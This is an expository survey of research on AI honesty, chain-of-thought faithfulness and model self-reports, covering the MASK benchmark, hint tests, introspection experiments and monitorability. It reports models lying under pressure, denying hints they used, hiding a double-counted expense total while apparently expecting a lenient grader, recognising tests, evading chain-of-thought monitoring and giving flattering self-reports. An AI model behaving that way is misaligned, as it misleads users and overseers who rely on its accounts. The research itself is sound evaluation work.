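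Stopping models from grading themselves isn't enough to remove bias from their judgments. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model was right only 41% of the time and Llama 51%. Across all the judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

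The three-source method would not reveal the problem. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions but share so many mistakes that every pair agrees 90% of the time. The method would estimate each model's accuracy at about 95%. If a fourth model had the same accuracy and agreement rates, the four would pass the test for independence, because all three products would be equal. Kim and colleagues recommend using ground truth to correct the scores for each combination of judge and model, which requires checking some of the answers.

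## AI systems: accuracy, honesty and accounts of reasoning

Checking a language model's answers against an answer key shows how often the model is right, but not why it makes mistakes. A model may get a question wrong because it lacks the information. It may also give the right answer whenever someone asks a neutral question but write the opposite in a press release, which would be insincere if a person did it.

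Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often mistake tests of factual accuracy for tests of honesty. A model that learns more facts then seems to have become more honest. Their benchmark scores accuracy and honesty separately.

### How MASK works

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of which its creators keep private. Each concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has four steps:

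1. The researchers give the model a pressure prompt, which is a realistic task that gives it an incentive to say something false about the proposition.
2. They ask it about the proposition three times without any pressure. If the answer is yes or no, they also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another language model, acting as a judge, works out what each response claims about the proposition.
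4. A program compares the model's statement under pressure with its belief, to measure honesty, and its belief with the facts, to measure accuracy.

The poverty example has four possible results.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
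| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row, the model's statement is true, like the deceived liar's in the Indian debate, but MASK counts it as a lie because it contradicts the model's neutral answer.

The pressure must give the model a reason to *say* something false without giving it a reason to change its belief. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that claim to present new evidence. They also excluded silly requests, such as asking a model to say that the Moon is made of cheese. MASK counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, so dodging the question doesn't count. A model's honesty score is the percentage of examples on which it doesn't lie.

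### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Models that knew more were not more honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings match exactly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

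Some later models do much better. Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, uses the private examples. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's published results for its own models, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with several others.

| Model | Honesty score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | Scale AI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | Scale AI |
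| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 95% | Scale AI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Code World Model | about 45% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |

These scores are not strictly comparable. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, for example, defines its score as the share of honest responses, so a model would get no credit for dodging a question.

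Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the model lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 but less often than the other models in the comparison. The test used 904 prompts, which gives a score near 95% a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between the top models could be due to chance.

The recent scores suggest that more capable models are not necessarily less honest. This fits Ren and colleagues' view that honesty depends on how developers design and fine-tune a model. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Before Opus 5's release, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model could tell real transcripts from synthetic imitations 95% of the time when comparing pairs. Those transcripts did not come from MASK, but the result makes it harder to assume that a high score on any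 test predicts how a model behaves elsewhere.

MASK also covers only part of honesty. On a different test, of factual knowledge, Anthropic found that Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 but also a 6% higher rate of false answers. The rates could both rise because Opus 5 declined to answer less often. A false answer given in good faith isn't a lie, but Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. MASK would miss these cases because it compares what a model claims in two settings and doesn't measure how confident the model is.

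### What counts as a model's belief

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Ren and colleagues try to avoid this dispute by treating a model's beliefs as the claims it consistently outputs when nothing pushes it toward different ones.

This definition allows ignorance to raise a model's honesty score. If a model's neutral answers to a question vary, MASK treats it as having no belief on that question and doesn't count its answer as a lie. Suppose two models each lie on 40% of the questions on which they have a belief. One has stable beliefs on 90 questions out of 100, so it lies on 36 and gets an honesty score of 64%. The other has stable beliefs on only 50, so it lies on 20 and scores 80%. Scale AI acknowledges the problem and reports that models dodge the question or lack a belief in roughly 25% to 35% of cases.

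The same effect could explain part of the negative correlation between honesty and computing power, since larger models give consistent answers more often. It probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, because Ren and colleagues found a similar overall pattern when they left out the cases without a belief.

A model could also say something false consistently. If a company trained its model to deny a product defect in every conversation, the model's neutral answers would all agree. MASK would treat the denial as the model's belief and classify the model as honest but misinformed. The two related questions might expose the denial, unless the company had trained the model to answer those falsely too.

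*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) criticises MASK's verdicts on individual responses. The researchers gave a language model the whole conversation and asked it whether the speaker had lied. Its verdicts often differed from MASK's, and it frequently identified lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. When the researchers read the conversations themselves, they frequently agreed with the model. This may be partly because MASK checks a single proposition, so it can miss a lie about something else in the same response. The researchers consider this less of a problem for comparing how often models lie than for identifying particular lies.

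Ren and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and these labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o follow-up questions, designed to remove the pressure, about whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases MASK had labelled honest or a lie. This second check is weak confirmation, because it compares two sets of answers that GPT-4o gave without pressure. If GPT-4o concealed something whenever anyone asked, both checks would miss it.

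### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A model's output can also include claims about the model itself, such as an account of how it reached an answer. Many models generate step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely these steps match the reasoning the model actually used.

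A correct answer doesn't show that the stated reasoning is faithful. Suppose a student copies an answer from her neighbour and then writes a valid proof of it. Both are correct, but the proof isn't how she got the answer. An examiner who checks only the mathematics won't notice anything wrong, but he could catch her by planting a wrong answer on the neighbour's paper and seeing whether she copies it.

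*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a similar experiment from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where Miles Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models gave that answer significantly more often, but they explained it with other reasons and didn't mention the suggestion.

Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) examined the same problem in reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Some reasoning models not only fail to mention a hint they used but deny seeing it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

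### The hint test step by step

*CRoS* (2026), which follows Turpin, Chen and others, describes one careful version of the test:

1. Ask the model questions without hints, and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the chain of thought in each of these cases admits that the hint influenced the answer.

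The score is

faithfulness = cases where the model switches and admits the influence / all cases where it switches.

Suppose a model answers 700 questions correctly, then switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them and reports the hint's influence in 120 of those 200 cases. Its score is 60%. The other 500 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the answer.

The hints have to be wrong because a model that can already answer correctly would probably give the same answer with or without a correct hint, so nobody could tell whether it had used one. Models also often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so some answers will match the hint by chance. Suppose 60 of the 700 answers would have changed even without a hint. On a test with four options, about a third of these, or 20, would match the hint by luck and be counted among the model's 200 switches. The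 model would then have mentioned the hint in 120 of the 180 cases where it really changed the answer, or 67%, but its score would still be 60%. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions to make such chance matches unlikely.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, uses a different measure. It tests both correct and incorrect hints, and counts how many explanations refer to the hint, using a program that searches for telltale wording. An explanation such as "the hint suggests B, but the symptoms point to C" could therefore count as an acknowledgement, even though the hint had no effect. The same model could get quite different scores from the two methods.

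Faithfulness also depends on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), it averaged 69.7% but ranged from 35.5% for one kind to 79.4% for another. *Lie to Me* also describes an earlier study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable ordinary models. But that study tested only sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people.

A reasoning model can also give two accounts of how it reached its answer, one in its chain of thought and another in the answer it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how they diverge. A user who sees only the answer may never learn about a hint that the chain of thought mentions. In tests where models took over a task partway through an attempt to sabotage AI safety research, the UK AI Security Institute found mismatches between reasoning and output in 1.6% of cases for Claude Opus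 5 and 15.6% for Claude Mythos 5. These figures measure how often the two accounts disagree, but accounts that agree could both be wrong.

### Tests without hints

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* studies ordinary questions. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, a model might say "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether the second is longer than the first. It might discuss the rivers' sources in one answer and their mouths in the other. Something other than the rivers' lengths, perhaps a tendency to say "yes", probably influenced at least one answer, and neither explanation mentions it. The study found that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others but not entirely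 faithful.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut language models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that they found the models could still reach the correct answer. If the answer stays the same without the last five steps, the model probably didn't need those steps. The evidence from inserted mistakes is weaker, since a model might notice a mistake and correct it without saying so.

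All these tests use what the model writes as evidence of a hidden process. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Parcalabescu and Frank's 2024 observation that such tests may measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally.

### How Claude adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described the method children learn at school. To add 36 and 59 this way, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 1, 3 and 5 to get 9.

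*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model internally used lookup tables to add numbers, not the standard algorithm. A lookup table could store the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Anyone who also knew that the total was in the nineties could then answer 95 without carrying.

The model's answer was correct, and the method it described works, but the model had not used that method. It had probably learned the explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and learned to add in some other way.

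When a model misdescribes its own method, the failure looks more like a lack of competence than of sincerity. The model may have had no access to its method, just as a person may be unable to say how she recognises a face. Under MASK's definition, the description would be a lie only if the model gave a different one when asked neutrally. Denying a hint that is plainly visible in the prompt is harder to excuse, because the model only has to report what it was given.

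Anthropic has also tried to translate a model's internal activity into words. The *System Card* for Opus 5 describes a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which produces short descriptions of what the model is representing at each point in a text. While auditing expenses, an early version of Opus 5 noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model said it would include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. In its final report, the model gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

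A reader could see without the tool that the model hadn't done what it said it would. The tool adds a possible explanation, but it is also a source that may be wrong. Anthropic mostly used the tool on conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the examples don't show how often a model's visible reasoning leaves out something important.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes an account false

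Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. No explanation lists every influence. Suppose a doctor examines a patient for a rare disease at a colleague's suggestion and finds convincing signs of it. If her notes record the signs but not the suggestion, they are incomplete but not false. Similarly, a hint might lead a model to an argument on which it then bases its answer.

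The best hint tests partly answer this objection. They use questions that the model normally gets right, and count only the cases in which it switches to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The hint therefore usually caused the switch, and a user deciding whether to trust the answer would want to know about it. If the model's account leaves out the hint, it may mislead her without containing a false statement. MASK wouldn't count the omission as a lie, since it counts only explicit falsehoods. So a low score on the hint test shows that a model's accounts leave out important influences, but not necessarily that they are untrue.

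Another reply is that hints are too easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a prompt without written reasoning, but it may need to write down intermediate results to solve a hard problem. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a reply titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. For example, if a model can multiply two twelve-digit numbers only by writing out the steps, and gets the wrong answer when someone removes them, its answer must depend at least partly on those steps.

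This is a good reason not to generalise from hints to all reasoning. But the steps a model needs to write out aren't always a complete account of its reasoning. A model might need to write out a long calculation and still leave out that it chose the method to please a grader, because that influence might need few words or none. A later model may also be able to solve the same problem without writing out the steps.

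Developers read models' chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, and monitorability is the term for how well this works. *Lie to Me* notes that a model can seem faithful but be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol because it can better control its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It adds that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning.

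### What each test uses as ground truth

Each test compares a model's statements with something else, and some tests depend more than others on facts about the outside world.

| Test | What it uses as ground truth | Does factual accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | An answer key | Yes |
| MASK honesty score | The model's own neutral answers | Only indirectly, since a model with fewer stable beliefs has fewer chances to lie |
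| Hint test | Whether adding a hint changes the answer | Only for choosing questions the model can answer |
| Contradictory questions | Logic | No |
| Internal analysis | The model's internal activity, as researchers interpret it | No |

For most of its examples, MASK could measure honesty without an answer key, because it compares one of the model's statements with others. This is strong separation for sincerity, but not for reliability. Suppose a model has true beliefs on 70% of yes-or-no questions and states its belief 95% of the time. If the two are independent, the earlier formula gives a reliability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%. Someone who knew only that the model was 95% honest couldn't tell how often its answers were true.

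The hint test shows how reliably a model reports what influenced its reasoning, but only for influences that researchers planted. A doctor who asks a model why it recommended a drug usually wants to know about influences that nobody planted, such as an advertisement in its training data. She can rely on the model's record with hints only if it reports those influences about as well. Reporting rates of 35.5% and 79.4% for different kinds of hint are a reason to doubt that it does.

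## AI systems: reports about goals, tendencies and internal states

A school that plans to use a language model as a tutor might ask it, "If a student insists that your correct answer is wrong, will you give in?" No reference book contains the answer, and the developers may not know it either, because training can produce such tendencies without anyone choosing them. The model's reply is a self-report, a statement by an AI system about its own reasoning, goals, tendencies or internal states.

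The school could check the reply by having people argue with the model and counting how often it gives in. Goals are harder to check than tendencies, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A model that helps its users may be pursuing their interests or their approval, and its behaviour would look the same until the two conflicted. An internal state, such as the concept a model is representing at a given moment, may not show in its behaviour. Researchers have therefore trained a preference into a model, or inserted a concept into its internal activity, and then asked the model about it, so that they have a known fact to check its report against.

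A self-report can be right without any self-knowledge. A man who says he gets impatient in traffic is probably right, but he could have said so just from knowing what people are like. Introspection is self-report that draws on the system's own internal states, not only on what an outsider could infer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) sets two conditions for it: the report must match the behaviour, and whatever produces the behaviour must also produce the report. Researchers can test the first condition by counting how often reports match behaviour, but the second is much harder to test.

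### Training in a preference and asking about it

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky or cautious choices. The examples contained no statement that the model liked risk. When the researchers later asked the models about themselves, the models described their new tendencies quite accurately.

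"Risky" or "cautious" is a very coarse description. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five weights, which the researchers drew at random between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the things he chose between. He took whichever option had the higher score:

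score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sub>5</sub>,

where each *w* is a weight and each *x* is the option's value on that feature, on a common scale. Suppose, with only two features, that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52. One with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so he takes the first.

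The models saw 50 choices for each character but never saw the weights. The test then had three steps:

1. Have the model make new choices for each character, and estimate from them the weights it actually uses.
2. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each feature.
3. Compare the reported weights with the actual ones.

The conversations had to be separate because a model that could see its own choices could infer the weights from them, as any outsider could. The weights had to be random so that the model couldn't guess them by common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

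| Reports compared with actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, compared with the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody trained, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody trained, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

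The figures are correlations, so 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The third row comes from training the models on correct reports for half the characters and testing them on the other half. For the last two rows, the models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, relying on their own ideas of what each would like, such as which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on accurate reports therefore carried over to other decisions. But every decision was between two options with five features each, and the experiment didn't test whether the training carried over to other kinds of internal process. Common sense can also help a model report accurately on the new characters. A model that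 assumes most people like sweet cereal may choose accordingly and report that sweetness matters, without using any information about how it chose.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected. Training a model to prefer high ceilings may, as a side effect, train it to say that it prefers them.

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, and found that a model can have a strong preference that its self-reports don't reveal. Early in training, the largest model's choices matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. After three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model on reports. Two smaller models learned the choices about as well as the largest did, but their reports ended up somewhat negatively correlated with their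 behaviour, and the researchers can't explain why.

A preference for high ceilings is harmless, but the same method can be used with traits that worry developers. Fine-tuning on apparently innocuous examples sometimes makes a model harmful in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that such models rated themselves as more harmful than they had before the fine-tuning. The ratings fell after the researchers trained the harmful behaviour away. The models saw no examples of their own misbehaviour before they answered.

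The self-ratings moved in the right direction, but whatever makes a model generate villainous text may also make it describe itself as a villain, as an actor playing Iago calls himself wicked. The description would then be part of the behaviour, not a report on it. Developers could still treat it as a warning sign, unless the harmful training had also taught the model to conceal its harmfulness.

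### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

Researchers can also test for introspection by checking whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model with the same evidence does. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own answers and trained a second model to predict the same features from the first one's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

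This was early evidence that models have some access to themselves that others lack. But Binder and colleagues acknowledged that a model could pass by working out its answer and then reading off the feature in question. Similarly, a person asked for the last digit of her answer to 17 × 6 can multiply, get 102, and say "2" without any insight into how she multiplies. The tutor could not use this method to tell the school how often it gives in, because that is a rate over many conversations and can't be read off a single answer.

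In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested predictions of such rates. They ran 12 model entries from six laboratories through nine behavioural tests, including one very like the school's question. In that test, a user disputes a model's correct answers, and the researchers record how often the model abandons them in each academic subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and those of "capable AI agents in general".

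| What the model was given | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than either (0.35). When models were given the exact questions, their answers matched both their own behaviour (0.27) and other models' behaviour (0.25). A model that read a record of its own past behaviour predicted the rest of its behaviour less well than a different model that read the same record (0.19 against 0.28).

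These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Models do behave nearly alike on the test of general knowledge, where they find the same subjects hard and only about 4% of the measurable variation is specific to a model. In tests of whether AI agents break the rules while carrying out tasks, about 97% of the variation is specific to a model. Self-reports based on a description were weak there too, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.08.

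The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained did have something specific to report, and they reported much of it. The two results are compatible if models can report a preference recently trained into them but have little access to tendencies they acquired in other ways. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour they had been trained on, but the gains did not transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour they were learning to predict.

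A report can also fail because the tendency isn't stable. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires and then tested their behaviour. Some questionnaires measured the Big Five, which are broad personality traits such as agreeableness. Others asked about attitudes and intentions towards the specific behaviour in the test. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, but when the questionnaire and the test were in the same conversation, answers about the specific behaviour predicted it with correlations of 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking.

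After a model states an intention, the statement remains in the conversation, and the model may simply act in line with it. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy after being asked only to evaluate it. When the questionnaire and the test were in separate conversations, the link between stated intentions and behaviour held for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour didn't repeat from one conversation to the next, so no earlier report could have predicted it. For implicit bias, the link within a single conversation was negative (−0.59), meaning that models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers.

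Asking the tutor is therefore a particularly bad way for the school to settle its question. The question is about sycophancy, and the tutor's conversations with students will differ from its interview with the school.

### Inserting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a method that doesn't depend on behaviour. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for text about some concept, subtract those for neutral text, and treat the difference, *v*, as the model's internal pattern for the concept. They then add it to the activations, *h*, while the model is doing something unrelated:

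*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. They tell the model that someone may have inserted a "thought" and ask whether it notices one. The researchers know what they inserted, so they can mark the answer.

In one example from Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), researchers inserted the pattern for text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, and the model reported an unexpected pattern that seemed to relate to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, the model succeeded in such trials about 20% of the time. Inserting a concept also tends to make a model write about it, so the model could identify the concept by reading its own words. The researchers therefore counted a success only if the model reported the insertion before it mentioned the concept.

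In another experiment, Anthropic made the model answer a question with the irrelevant word "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. But when Anthropic also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the answer, the model said it had meant the word and gave a reason. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model checks its answer against what it had planned. If so, the model drew on an internal state to judge whether it had meant the word, even though it invented the reason.

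In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) distinguished a model's ability to notice that a concept has been inserted into its processing from its ability to name that concept. They inserted each of 821 concepts into two large open models at various layers, the successive stages of a model's processing.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an insertion, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
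| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms with nothing inserted | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete and pleasant things. If they could identify the inserted concept, their wrong guesses should at least have been close to it, such as "lake" for "ocean". Right answers also came later in the response than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the insertion before the model began its answer, the model detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect *that* something unusual has happened, and that the inserted concept then pushes them towards the right word.

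Even the detection rates need careful interpretation. Finding no false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Insertions can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to certain questions, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes. At one setting, Qwen claimed to detect the feeling of having hands 29% of the time. At many layers, it was as likely to report an insertion in *another* model as in itself. At the other layers, it still detected insertions more often than it made such absurd claims, so a bias towards "yes" probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

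People may work in a similar way. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by citing causes that had nothing to do with it. For instance, a shopper might take the jacket nearest the door and say that she liked the fabric. In their models, Lederman and Mahowald see the same combination of a real signal that something happened and an invented account of what it was. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that Nisbett and Wilson's subjects were sincere, so asking them to be more honest wouldn't have helped.

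### Right answers from surface cues

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that even the detection is introspective. A model might detect that something is odd without distinguishing its internal activity from the text in front of it. To test this, they added trials in which they left the activations alone but put strange instructions in the prompt, such as telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B, which had done well at detecting insertions, often reported an insertion in these trials too. When it had to choose between a change to the prompt, a change to its "thoughts" and no change, it performed near chance. Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

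The models' reports are evidence that something unusual has happened, but not that anyone has tampered with their activations, just as an alarm that goes off for both smoke and steam doesn't establish that there is a fire. The odd instructions were in plain view, so a model that could inspect its own states should have easily distinguished them from something inserted into its activations.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments resembling biofeedback, in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Models do this well, which earlier researchers took as a sign that they can monitor their own activations. But if one group consists mostly of sentences about cruel acts, a model can label new sentences by their meaning, just as a woman who has just run upstairs can predict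 that her pulse is fast without feeling it. When Singh and colleagues used a pattern of activations unrelated to meaning, performance fell close to what a model would get by always choosing the more common label. In a variant of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input did about as well as the models.

They also argue that a report can depend on internal states without being introspection. A model uses its activations when it labels a film review "positive", for example, but nobody calls that introspection. For them, introspection requires a second process that monitors the first. This definition is reasonable, but someone who only wants to use self-reports as evidence could accept a weaker requirement, that the reports reliably track the internal states, even in untested cases, however they are produced.

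Konrad's *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* suggests that a model's reports about its internal state may change even when the state does not. Konrad altered the activations of three open models, asked for reports about states resembling emotions, and varied the example answers in the prompt. The reports moved towards the examples, even when the examples came from the wrong source. Telling the model which intervention the question was about reduced the effect. Konrad recommends holding the intervention constant and changing the prompt before treating accurate reports as evidence that a model can read its own states.

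*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) similarly argues that if a model's description of itself changes with the framing of the question, the "I" in its reports can't always refer to the same thing, and collecting more reports doesn't produce better evidence.

### Does accuracy about the world predict accuracy about oneself?

Blandfort and Pawar gave each of 12 model entries 1,140 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and compared its score with how well its self-reports matched its behaviour. The correlation was 0.48, but with so few entries it could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.12). The standard 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.13 to 0.83, and the true interval is probably wider because three of the models appear twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. When the models could see the exact test questions before predicting their own behaviour, the correlation was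 only 0.04.

Even if a larger study found that better-informed models give more accurate self-reports, that wouldn't show that they have greater self-knowledge. A model that has learned more about the world has probably also learned more about AI systems, and can describe itself correctly by describing a typical one. To find self-knowledge, researchers have to look for an advantage in accuracy that holds only for the model's own behaviour.

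| Models | Self-report from a description | Prediction about itself, given the exact questions | Prediction about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | How much better its predictions fit its own behaviour than smaller models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Frontier models, reasoning off | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Frontier models, reasoning on | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

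The most capable models made somewhat better predictions when they reasoned first, but they improved just as much at predicting AI agents in general. The values in the last column don't rise with capability.

Capability seemed to matter more in other experiments. Anthropic found that its most capable models at the time were best at detecting inserted concepts. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all the layers of Qwen3 models, only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. But the smaller models made almost equally good choices, so skill at the task did not guarantee self-knowledge. Early in training, the largest model also had the skill without the self-knowledge. GPT-4o's reports were hardly better than GPT-4o-mini's.

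On present evidence, a model's record on factual questions gives little reason to believe its reports about itself. Because it is uncertain whether accuracy about chemistry carries over to self-reports, even a thousand correct chemistry answers can raise confidence in a self-report only so far. A user who wants to trust self-reports needs a record of checked self-reports, preferably about the same kind of tendency.

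### Ignorance or insincerity

Suppose the tutor tells the school that it never gives in, but it gives in during 40% of arguments. It may have no access to this tendency, which would be a failure of competence, or it may represent the tendency and deny it, which would be a failure of sincerity. The difference affects what developers should try to fix. If a model has no access to the answer to a yes-or-no question about itself, its competence is 50%, and its reliability is also 50% by the earlier formula, however sincere it is. Training such a model to be more honest won't make its self-reports more accurate.

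The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study gave flattering answers about themselves, of a kind that would look like concealment in a person. On questions where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, they estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. On one test of dangerous tendencies, they nearly always answered that they would do nothing wrong, though they gave graded estimates for AI agents in general.

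Another explanation is that "Would you do this?" invites a statement of intention. Someone who answers "I would never cheat" may be expressing resolve rather than estimating how often they would cheat. Even if the models were withholding something, it was mostly knowledge about AI systems in general, because the difference between a model's answers to the two questions did not correspond to how its behaviour differed from that of other models.

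Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, a survey technique for embarrassing questions. Respondents say only how many items on a list are true, so nobody has to admit to any one of them. The technique recovered no information where direct questions had failed. This favours ignorance over concealment as the explanation, but the researchers accept that their tests can't fully distinguish the two.

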